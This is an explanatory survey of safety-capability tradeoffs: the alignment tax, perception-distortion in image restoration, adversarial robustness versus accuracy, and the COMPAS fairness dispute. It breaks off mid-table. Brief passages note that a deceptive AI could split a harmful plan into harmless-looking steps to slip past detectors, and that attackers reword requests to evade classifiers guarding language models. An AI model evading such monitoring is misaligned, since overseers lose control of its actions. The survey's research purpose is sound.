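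The table uses made-up figures for a technology that is almost harmless until investment in its capability reaches $10 billion. From then on, a lasting solution costs $5 billion in total, continual work costs 10% of the investment in capability, and a mixture of the two costs $5 billion plus 2% of that investment.

| Investment in capability | Tax with a lasting solution | Tax with continual work | Tax with a mixture |
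|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 50% | 10% | 52% |
| $100 billion | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| $1 trillion | 0.5% | 10% | 2.5% |

The tax starts at 1% in every column, so an early measurement is little help in predicting its later size. Cotton-Barratt guesses that how high the tax peaks matters most for whether developers can coordinate to pay it, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and the tax's final level. A tax that never exceeded 0.1% would be relatively easy to pay, but developers would need very serious coordination if safety ever required 1,000 times as much investment as capability.

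Cotton-Barratt expects the alignment tax to peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Weaker systems have fewer ways to cause a catastrophe, and by the time much stronger ones exist, researchers should have better theory and more practice. In between, AI may speed up capability research more than safety research, partly because capability progress is easier to measure. A reader of *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* also expected a threshold below which every agent is essentially safe, but placed it not far above the ability of an average human.

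A theorem about the final level of the tax could therefore fail to cover the most dangerous period. The table assumes a single standard of safety, whereas Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk people might tolerate, and suggests that the curves for AI may lie far apart because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

### Concentrating the tax on dangerous actions

Developers might also lower the total cost by spending it unevenly. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (2026) proposes using very expensive safety measures only for the few actions that could lead to catastrophe. If all actions normally cost the same, and a share p of them now costs m times as much, the total cost rises by

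p × (m − 1)

If 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much, the total cost rises by 0.001 × 99, or 9.9%. Leike thought an increase of about that size might be prohibitive in a competitive market. But spreading the same money evenly across all actions would add only 9.9% to the spending on each dangerous action. If 1% of actions needed the 100-fold spending instead of 0.1%, the total cost would almost double.

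The extra money could pay for more checks while the AI works, or for a more thoroughly vetted model. To decide where to spend it, developers could learn to recognise critical tasks, such as developing the next generation of AI or changing an important database. They could also organise the work so that few actions are critical. Many companies already do this with money, by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and making everyone else submit a request.

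The total cost stays low only if the developer can recognise the dangerous actions in advance. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million actions are dangerous, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The developer would pay for expensive treatment of 900 dangerous actions and 9,990 harmless ones. The total cost would rise by 108%, and 100 dangerous actions would still go unprotected. To keep the rise near 10%, the detector would have to flag no more than about one in 10,000 harmless actions.

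Restricting access reduces this problem, because designers decide beforehand which parts of a system can do serious damage. It helps less if the risk is spread across many ordinary tasks, which the proposal's author considers unlikely but doesn't rule out, or if a deceptive system could divide a harmful plan into steps that each looked harmless.

### What the two sides disagree about

Optimists can accept the constrained-optimum lemma, and pessimists can accept that better methods reduce some losses. Their remaining disagreements are largely about facts:

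1. Can a safe model match the best model that developers could build without the safety requirement? The useful comparison is with a model trained only to be helpful, not with a base model.
2. When a safe model scores lower, has it lost an ability or does it only decline to use it? Researchers can look for the missing answers in its internal probabilities, or check whether a little retraining brings them back.
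3. Does the loss shrink as models and their training data grow? Developers would need to apply the same recipe at several sizes and hold the standard of safety fixed.
4. Can developers recognise dangerous requests and actions in advance? The relevant figures are the rates of misses and false alarms, including when somebody is trying to disguise the danger.
5. Does training for safety damage the parts of a model that it needs for other work? Yao assumed a conflict between the gradients of safety and capability, but researchers can calculate gradients in real models and see how often they conflict.
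6. How quickly does the necessary spending on safety rise as AI becomes more capable? Estimates for successive generations of AI, at the same level of risk, would show whether the tax is still climbing.

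## Is the loss forced on every method? Accuracy and realism in image restoration

Researchers who expect the alignment tax to fall are counting on better methods. A theorem can prove them wrong only if it covers every method, including those nobody has invented yet. Image restoration, the task of recovering a photograph from a noisy, blurred or low-resolution copy, has such a theorem. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proves that beyond a certain point, no restoration program can become more accurate unless its results look less like real photographs.

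### Error and realism

In their model, noise or blur turns an original image x into a degraded image y. The restoration algorithm receives only y and estimates x, and it may use random numbers to do so.

Distortion is the average error of the restored image compared with the original, for example the average squared difference between their pixels. Perceptual quality, or realism, is measured without reference to the particular original, as the distance between the probability distribution of the algorithm's outputs and that of natural images. If the distributions are identical, nobody can tell restored images from real ones better than by guessing. If d is the total variation distance, a standard measure, the best possible judge is right with probability 1/2 + d/2.

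An algorithm could achieve perfect realism by ignoring y and returning a random photograph, but its error would be large. An algorithm that minimises squared error produces less realistic images. Several originals could usually have produced the same y, and the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by probability, so several sharp faces are averaged into a blurred one.

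Choosing the single most probable original avoids blur, but the outputs as a group can still look unlike the original collection. Blau and Michaeli tried this method on noisy pictures of handwritten digits, mixed with some blank images. As the noise increased, the method returned blanks more often, so its outputs looked less like the original collection.

### Why no algorithm escapes

Blau and Michaeli define the tradeoff as a function:

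P(D) = the smallest distance from natural images that any algorithm can achieve with an average error of at most D

By the constrained-optimum lemma, this function never rises as D increases, since a looser limit on error only admits more algorithms.

The function is also convex if the distance is, that is, if a mixture of two output distributions is never further from natural images than the average of their two distances. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two algorithms on the curve restores each image. The combined method's error is halfway between the two algorithms' errors, and its realism is at least as good as the halfway point. The curve therefore never rises above a straight line between any two of its points. It is steepest near the minimum error, where a small further gain in accuracy requires a large loss of realism.

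The theorem applies to every possible rule for turning y into an estimate, including rules that would require unlimited computing power or perfect knowledge of natural images. The only restriction is that the rule has no information about the original except y. A larger model can bring a developer closer to the curve but can't move it, because the theorem already allows for the best possible model.

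A curve that never rises could still be flat, and then there would be no tradeoff. Suppose the original is a single number, equally likely to be 1 or −1, and we see it with random noise added. Guessing 1 when the noisy value is positive and −1 when it is negative makes the fewest mistakes. Half the guesses are 1 and half are −1, as in the originals, so realism requires no extra mistakes. Now suppose the original is 1 or −1 with a probability of 40% each and 0 with a probability of 20%. If the noise has a variance of one, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes never guesses 0, so its outputs don't match the proportions in the originals.

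Blau and Michaeli proved that such exceptions are fragile. If the degradation loses information and only one algorithm achieves the minimum error, some arbitrarily small change in the data or the degradation restores the conflict between accuracy and realism. For squared error, the conflict always exists unless the minimum error is zero, because the variance of the outputs with the least squared error is lower than that of the originals by exactly the minimum error.

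The tradeoff disappears if the degraded image y contains enough information to determine the original x. A perfect algorithm then returns x every time, with no error and complete realism.

### The size of the loss

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found an exact formula for squared error. They measured realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the values in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. If P is the distance from natural images that a user will tolerate, the lowest possible error is

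D(P) = D* + (P* − P)²

for P between zero and P*. Here D* is the minimum error, and P* is the distance from natural images at that minimum. Tolerating a distance greater than P* brings no further reduction in error.

The formula has a geometric explanation. The error of any algorithm equals D* plus the average squared difference between its output and the minimum-error output. An algorithm with perfect realism must in effect move the minimum-error outputs until their distribution matches that of the originals. The smallest change that does this adds P*² to the error. If the outputs only need to come within P of the originals' distribution, the algorithm can move them by P* − P, which adds (P* − P)² to the error.

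For example, suppose the original is a single number drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of one, and the noise also has a variance of one. The minimum-error estimate is half of y. Its error is 0.5 and its outputs have a variance of 0.5, so their standard deviation is 0.707, compared with one for the originals. P* is the difference, 0.293, which is 0.086 when squared. With perfect realism, the error is therefore at least 0.5 + 0.086 = 0.586.

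| Method | Estimate | Average squared error | Distance from the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum error | 0.5y | 0.5 | 0.293 |
| Halfway | 0.604y | 0.521 | 0.146 |
| Best with perfect realism | 0.707y | 0.586 | 0 |
| Posterior sampling | Random draw with mean 0.5y and variance 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ignoring y | Random draw with mean 0 and variance 1 | 2.0 | 0 |

Posterior sampling, a common method in image restoration, picks one of the possible originals at random, according to how probable each is given y. Blau and Michaeli proved that its average squared error is exactly twice the minimum. Given y, the true original and the sample are independent draws from the same distribution, and the average squared difference between two such draws is twice the variance. The minimum error is this variance averaged over all y.

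In this example, perfect realism requires at least 17% more squared error, but posterior sampling, a common method, adds 100%. Similarly, when Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs for enlarging images, the most realistic ones had nearly twice the squared error of the most accurate. According to Freirich and colleagues, posterior sampling achieves perfect realism with the least error only under special conditions, such as when y reveals some components of the image exactly and nothing about the rest. They think such conditions are unlikely in most practical cases.

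The increase in error from requiring perfect realism also depends on the noise. If the noise variance rises from one to nine, the minimum error becomes 0.9, and perfect realism raises it by 52%. With ten independent measurements of the same original, each with a noise variance of one, the minimum error falls to 0.091, and perfect realism raises it by only 2.4%. With a hundred measurements, the increase is 0.25%. Better equipment can therefore make the tradeoff negligible, even though no algorithm could do so from a single measurement.

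### Two definitions of realism

The 17% figure assumes a lenient test of realism, which compares all the outputs with all the originals but ignores which y produced each output. The estimate 0.707y passes this test. It fails a stricter test that takes y into account, because it always gives the same output for the same y, although the possible originals vary. The stricter test requires the outputs for each y to have the same distribution as the possible originals for that y. Posterior sampling meets this requirement, but it raises the added error to 100%. *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) derives the whole tradeoff curve under the strict definition for cases where the possible originals follow a normal distribution. Error falls from twice the minimum at perfect realism to the minimum itself as the realism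 requirement is relaxed.

The result closest to a safety concern also uses the strict definition. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) studied hallucinations, which are realistic details that were not in the original image. They measured uncertainty by entropy power, which reflects how widely an algorithm's errors are spread, and proved that a perfectly realistic algorithm has at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem. They want practitioners to know about this tradeoff and consider putting safety ahead of appearance.

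This conclusion depends on the choice of judge. In the Gaussian example, 0.707y has perfect realism by the lenient definition and adds no uncertainty of this kind, because for any given y it shifts all the possible errors by the same amount without changing their spread. Its squared error is still 17% above the minimum, so this kind of realism reduces accuracy by one measure but not by the other.

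Neither definition is certain to match what people mean by realistic. *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2026) points out that researchers usually adopt a distance between distributions as an accepted modelling assumption, without deriving it from first principles. Blau and Michaeli acknowledge that nobody yet knows which distance best reflects human perception, though their theorem holds for nearly all the candidates. They also found that the tradeoff tends to be milder for error measures that reflect an image's content.

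### Choosing a point on the curve

A user can choose a different compromise between accuracy and realism for each image. Freirich and colleagues proved that, for squared error and Wasserstein-2 distance, weighted averages of the outputs of the optimal algorithms at the two ends of the curve give every optimal compromise in between. They tested this on two existing programs for enlarging images, one accurate and one realistic. One of the averages had almost the same error as an older program (18.15 against 18.09) and was closer to the originals in distribution. The older program was therefore not an optimal compromise, and its users could have had more realism with almost no loss of accuracy.

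More recent methods need only one trained model. Wang and colleagues use a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps and normally adds some fresh noise at each step. Adding no fresh noise gives the minimum-error estimate, and adding the full amount gives posterior sampling. They proved that the amounts in between are optimal under the strict definition if the possible originals follow a normal distribution.

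Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models*, start instead from an estimate of the most probable original, add noise to it, and then remove the noise with a diffusion model. Adding more noise is meant to make the result more realistic but less accurate.

In *Flow Map Denoisers*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) trained a model that can jump directly from one noise level to another, and used the length of the jump to control the balance between accuracy and realism. They proved that adjusting this length follows the optimal curve exactly, under the lenient definition, for normally distributed data that varies equally in every direction. For photographs they relied on experiments, in which the range of available compromises widened as the noise increased, as the theory predicts.

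Zilberstein and colleagues also compared their method with that of Zhang and colleagues on 50 photographs of animals, blurred and with noise added. They estimated realism by FID, a standard measure of the distance between two collections of images, for which lower scores are better. Moving from the most accurate of three settings to the most realistic raised their own method's root-mean-square error by 13% and improved its FID from 37.8 to 24.5. For Zhang and colleagues' method, the error rose by only 3% and FID improved from 41.8 to 26.8. In theory, posterior sampling doubles the squared error, which would raise the root-mean-square error by 41%. Much of the improvement in realism was therefore possible with a fairly small increase in error, although 50 images are a small sample for estimating FID.

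These controls don't always work as intended. When Zhang and colleagues used a version of their method to fill in missing pixels in images with little noise, adding more noise during restoration made the results less accurate and less realistic (FID rose from 61 to 92). They explain that low noise leaves fewer plausible originals, so accuracy and realism conflict less.

### What carries over to AI safety

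Neither accuracy nor realism is a safety property, so the theorem isn't evidence for an alignment tax. An inaccurate holiday photograph harms nobody. An invented detail in a medical scan could be dangerous, but accuracy also makes the scan useful. A doctor who chooses the most accurate restoration therefore gives up realism, which isn't the purpose of the scan.

The theorem is more useful as a model of how a loss can be unavoidable for every method. The restoration algorithm lacks information it would need to determine the right answer, and no amount of computing can recover it. A chatbot asked about poisons is in a similar position, since it may have no way to find out whether a toxicologist or a murderer is asking. Language models whose confidence matches the frequency of facts in their training data have a related problem, because they may have to make some facts up.

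A safety requirement usually excludes particular outputs, such as working instructions for a weapon, whereas realism requires all the outputs together to match a target distribution. With squared error, realism is always a binding constraint if y has lost information, because the minimum-error outputs never have that distribution. A safety requirement need not be binding, because the system may be able to recognise and omit the excluded outputs without affecting anything else of value.

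Even closely related problems need their own proofs. *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) extends the study of accuracy and realism to image compression, where file size is also limited. It notes that some results about the best algorithms for restoration, including formulas for normally distributed data, don't carry over directly. Chatbots differ from image restoration much more than compression does, so the restoration results can't be assumed to apply to them.

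Like the frontier that Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived for language models, Blau and Michaeli's curve covers every algorithm but shifts if the conditions that the theorem holds fixed change. Here the fixed condition is the kind of degradation, which a photographer can change by taking ten exposures instead of one. A chatbot's developer can't give it direct knowledge of a user's intentions, but could ask a user with a question about poisons to prove that they work in a toxicology laboratory.

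## Do the theorem's assumptions hold for real data? Robustness and accuracy in classifiers

Blau and Michaeli's tradeoff appears in almost any collection of images if the degraded copies have lost information. Other tradeoff theorems hold only for certain kinds of data, so their practical importance depends on whether real data is of those kinds. The best-known example concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that for some data, no classifier can be very accurate both on ordinary inputs and on inputs that an adversary has altered.

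### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier fail. The changes to an image are often too small for people to notice. The adversary attacks the finished model, whereas the malicious contributors in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' work add bad training data.

Researchers usually limit how far the adversary can change each number in an image. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, each between 0 and 255, and a common limit, written 8/255, lets the adversary change every number by up to 8. Standard accuracy, or clean accuracy, is the share of unaltered images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right whatever the adversary does within the limit. Robust accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy, because the adversary can always do nothing.

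The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step, an algorithm searches for the permitted change to each training image that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to do better on the altered image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the standard ten-step search makes each training step take nine times as much computation.

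Adversarial training also lowers standard accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues trained the same type of network in three ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and tested the networks with a limit of 8/255.

| Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Half unaltered, half altered | 84.7% | 37.6% |
| Altered | 79.6% | 41.9% |

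### A proof that robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues then invented simple data for which no training method could avoid such a loss. Each input has a label, either 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature matches the label with probability p. Each input also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. Their mean is η (eta), a small positive number, if the label is 1, and −η if the label is −1.

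Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it falls on the correct side of zero 99.9% of the time. The most accurate classifier therefore relies on the weak features and hardly needs the strong one.

An adversary who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move each weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03 (or the reverse). The average of the weak features then gives the wrong label in 99.9% of cases. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

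The theorem covers everything between these two classifiers. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against this adversary is at most

δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 1%, the limit is 0.01 × 19, or 19%.

The proof works because altered inputs look exactly like certain ordinary ones. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong feature has the wrong sign while the weak features still lean towards the right label. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on only 1% of all inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. Under attack, the same conflict appears in 95% of inputs, but the strong feature is now right. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs from the ordinary ones, so it still follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, and gets at most 19% of all attacked inputs right this way. In the other 5%,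 all the evidence favours the wrong label. A classifier could get some of these right by going against the evidence, but it would then make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and its robust accuracy would still be at most 19%.

No classifier can avoid this limit, even with unlimited data and computing power. But the necessary loss in standard accuracy is small. If standard accuracy falls from 99% to 96%, the limit on robust accuracy rises from 19% to 76%, and a classifier with 95% standard accuracy can also have 95% robust accuracy. When the weak features together are almost perfect, full robustness lowers standard accuracy by about 1 − p, where p is how often the strong feature is right. A strong feature that was right 99.9% of the time would therefore reduce the loss to about a tenth of a percentage point. The theorem shows that a tax can exist, but its size for real images depends on how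 well a classifier can do with features that an adversary can't reverse.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's failures under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lies close enough to its decision boundary, where its answer changes, for the adversary to push across. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary model had a natural error of 7.8% and a boundary error of 92.2%. Training on altered images raised natural error to 20.4% and lowered boundary error to 37.6%, so robust error, the sum of the two, fell from 100% to 58%.

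The formula holds for every classifier, but it doesn't prove a tradeoff, since both kinds of error could be zero if the data allowed it. Zhang and colleagues give an example where they can't both be zero. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes as wide as the adversary's limit. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but the adversary can push every input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

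Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error. One term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the other penalises the model if altering an image changes its output. A developer chooses how much weight to give the second term. The method won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries, and Bartoldson and colleagues still used it in 2024.

### The distance between classes

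In both of these invented examples, the adversary can make an input of one class look like a normal input of another. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this is possible in four standard image sets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference between corresponding pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then looked for the closest pair of images from different classes.

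| Image set | Usual limit on the adversary | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (animals) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images, every pair of images from different classes was at least three times as far apart as the usual limit on how far an adversary may move an image. In Restricted ImageNet, they were at least 36 times as far apart. Twice the limit is enough for a classifier with perfect standard and robust accuracy to exist. This classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. If classes are at least 2r apart and the adversary moves an image by less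 than r, the image remains closer to its own class than to any other. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to such data because it assumes that classes overlap.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff is not inherent but results from current training methods. Their measurements don't fully support this. The classifier in their proof requires knowledge of every possible image in each class, but they measured distances only within four finite collections. Separation is also easy to achieve, as Bubeck and Sellke (2021) point out in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly always far enough apart for a smooth function to fit any labels, even random ones. A robust and accurate classifier would exist for those points too, but nobody could learn to predict the random label of a new point. Yang and colleagues' result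 shows that a classifier with perfect knowledge of these images can avoid the tradeoff, but one that has to learn from examples may still face it.

Human vision is another reason to think that a robust and accurate classifier exists. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue that people are such a classifier, since researchers usually choose changes to images that people can't notice. Tsipras and colleagues had already questioned this argument, pointing out that people score lower than the best models on some tests, perhaps because the models use fragile details that people ignore.

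People are also less robust than the argument assumes. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their best CIFAR-10 classifier with a limit of 8/255, and it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 then tried to classify those 2,629 altered images. By the researchers' criteria, 727 no longer fitted their original labels. Some were unrecognisable, but for 39% of the 727, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. Yang and colleagues' theorem still holds for these images, because it counts the original label as correct whatever the altered image looks like. But a classifier with perfect robust accuracy would sometimes have to give an answer that most people would consider wrong.

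### Why trained models still lose accuracy

If a good classifier exists, training must be failing to find it. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 93% on its training images but only 44% on new ones, so it had learned to resist attacks on the images it had seen without learning a general rule. They got better results by adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On the house numbers, dropout raised a TRADES model's robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% and its standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, still below the best ordinary model's 96.7%.

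One explanation is a shortage of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes of points scattered around opposite centres in d dimensions. They set the scatter so that a classifier could reach 99% standard accuracy from a single example. A rule learned from one example is slightly wrong in every dimension. On ordinary inputs these errors mostly cancel, but an adversary can exploit all of them at once. If the limit on the adversary is fixed, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as the square root of d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better than guessing against the adversary with far fewer examples.

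A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55. This is only a rough guide to scale, because the theorem has unspecified constants and real photographs don't follow its distributions. The need for extra examples can also disappear with different data. If every number in an unaltered input is either 1 or −1, a classifier can first round each number to the nearer of the two, which removes any small change. Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness then needs no more examples than standard accuracy. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and rounding their pixels, with no other change to the training, gave almost the best robustness then known against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

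More surprisingly, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that additional correct examples can make a model less accurate, even when a perfect and robust solution exists. A small example based on theirs shows how. Suppose an output is always twice one quantity and doesn't depend on a second. Both quantities are zero in all the training data, so a learner that picks the smallest weights that fit the data gives each a weight of zero. Adding an example in which both quantities are one and the output is two changes both weights to one. The first weight is now closer to the correct value, but the second is further away. If the quantities are uncorrelated in new data and average zero, with variances of one and ten, the mean squared error rises from 4 to 11.

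Unlabelled data can solve this problem, because it shows how much each quantity varies. In robust self-training, an ordinary model first labels many new inputs, and the robust model is trained both to match those labels and to resist attacks. In the example, the learner would choose weights that fit the extra data point while changing the ordinary model's predictions as little as possible. The weights would be about 1.8 and 0.2, and the error would fall to 0.4. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the method eliminates the tradeoff in linear problems without noise. On CIFAR-10, it improved both standard and robust accuracy compared with ordinary adversarial training, whatever the number of labelled images.

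It is less certain that enough data would eliminate the loss in real networks. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in standard accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they added labelled CIFAR-10 images. But Tsipras and colleagues found, most clearly on MNIST, that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few training examples and reduced it when there were many.

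Robust models may also need to be larger. Bubeck and Sellke measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a model's output can change for each unit of change in its input. Suppose a model fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than it could by learning only the true pattern. Its Lipschitz constant must then be at least roughly

√(n × d / number of parameters)

With n parameters, this is the square root of d, or about 55 for images the size of CIFAR-10's. Reducing it to about one takes n × d parameters. The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions which means that a smooth function gives nearly the same output for almost every input. Any one smooth function is therefore very unlikely to match a long list of noisy labels. A family of functions is likely to contain a match only if it is enormous, and a family that large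 takes many parameters.

This tax falls on model size, so a developer who can afford a bigger model need not lose any accuracy. Bubeck and Sellke guessed, in a passage they call highly speculative, that good robust models for ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 million to one billion in the robust models of the time. They note that a developer might avoid their law by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) also finds that for more general data, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough.

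### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust classifiers with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. A 2019 model trained with unlabelled images has a robust accuracy of 59.5% on CIFAR-10. The best model on the leaderboard now reaches 75.3%.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model in each category, the best ordinary model, and the average standard accuracy lost by robust models whose exact architecture also has a published score after ordinary training.

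| Test and limit | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average loss, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per number | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in total (Euclidean distance) | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per number | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per number | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

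Bunzel also reports a larger average loss of 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, but that average includes robust models compared with ordinary models of only a similar architecture. At least one of these comparisons seems to use the ordinary model's score on the easier CIFAR-10, so the 14.0 figure is more reliable.

The gap in standard accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed. On CIFAR-10, the average robust model from 2019 was 12.4 points behind the best ordinary model available that year, and the average one from 2024 was 8.1 points behind. On ImageNet, the gap fell from 25.0 points to 13.7. The leaderboard has no models newer than 2024, so we can't tell from it whether progress has continued. New defences still reduce standard accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports better robustness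 than competing add-on defences and a modest drop in standard accuracy, which it calls "a common trade-off".

Larger models have improved both robust and standard accuracy. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites AdvXL, a 2024 project that trained a model with about a billion parameters on about five billion examples. The model reached 71% robust accuracy and 83.9% standard accuracy on ImageNet, ahead of the leaderboard's most robust model on both. One would expect this if much of the accuracy loss came from too little data and too small a model, though the model's standard accuracy was still seven points below that of the best ordinary model.

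Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that size alone will be enough. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted formulas to the results. These formulas helped them build a CIFAR-10 model with 73.7% robust accuracy, the highest at the time, and 93.7% standard accuracy. But the formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, close to the researchers' estimate of human robust accuracy. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024.

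This prediction assumes the same kind of network and training method, and a more efficient method could reach the same level sooner, so the prediction is not a lower bound. The test images also account for part of the predicted ceiling. Without the 727 images that no longer fitted their labels, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.5% to 96.5%. Bad test images therefore can't explain the remaining gap of about 17 points.

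All these figures depend on a strict limit on how far an adversary can change each image. Someone trying to get past a classifier that guards a language model can reword a request completely, so we can't take reassurance there from the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. Language models have a defence that those image classifiers lack, which is to use more computing power on reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found that this helped OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist many attacks, but not reliably when the rules about harmful requests were ambiguous. More reasoning also improves the models' ordinary performance, so the tax here is mostly the extra computing power. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but more reasoning made them easier to attack when attackers could gain access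 to that reasoning.

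## Is it capability that is lost? Fairness criteria that cannot all be met

An image classifier that becomes robust but makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs has lost some capability. The best-known impossibility theorems about fairness, however, show that a system can't meet several standards of fairness at once, not that fairness makes it less accurate.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. American judges use such scores when deciding whether to jail people before trial. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined its record in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, Black people were about half as likely as white people to have a low-risk rating. ProPublica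 concluded that COMPAS was biased. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains that the two sides were using different measures:

- The false positive rate is the share of people who don't reoffend but have a high-risk rating.
- The false negative rate is the share of people who do reoffend but have a low-risk rating.
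- The positive predictive value is the share of people with a high-risk rating who do reoffend.

ProPublica compared false positive and false negative rates, while Northpointe compared predictive values. Other critics of ProPublica preferred calibration, which means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. COMPAS roughly meets that standard too. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of seven reoffended.

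### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova proved that the disagreement was unavoidable. If p is a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates and PPV is the positive predictive value. The formula follows from counting. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a tool has a predictive value of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% for both.

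| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone with a high-risk rating | 500 | 300 |
| False alarms | 150 | 90 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

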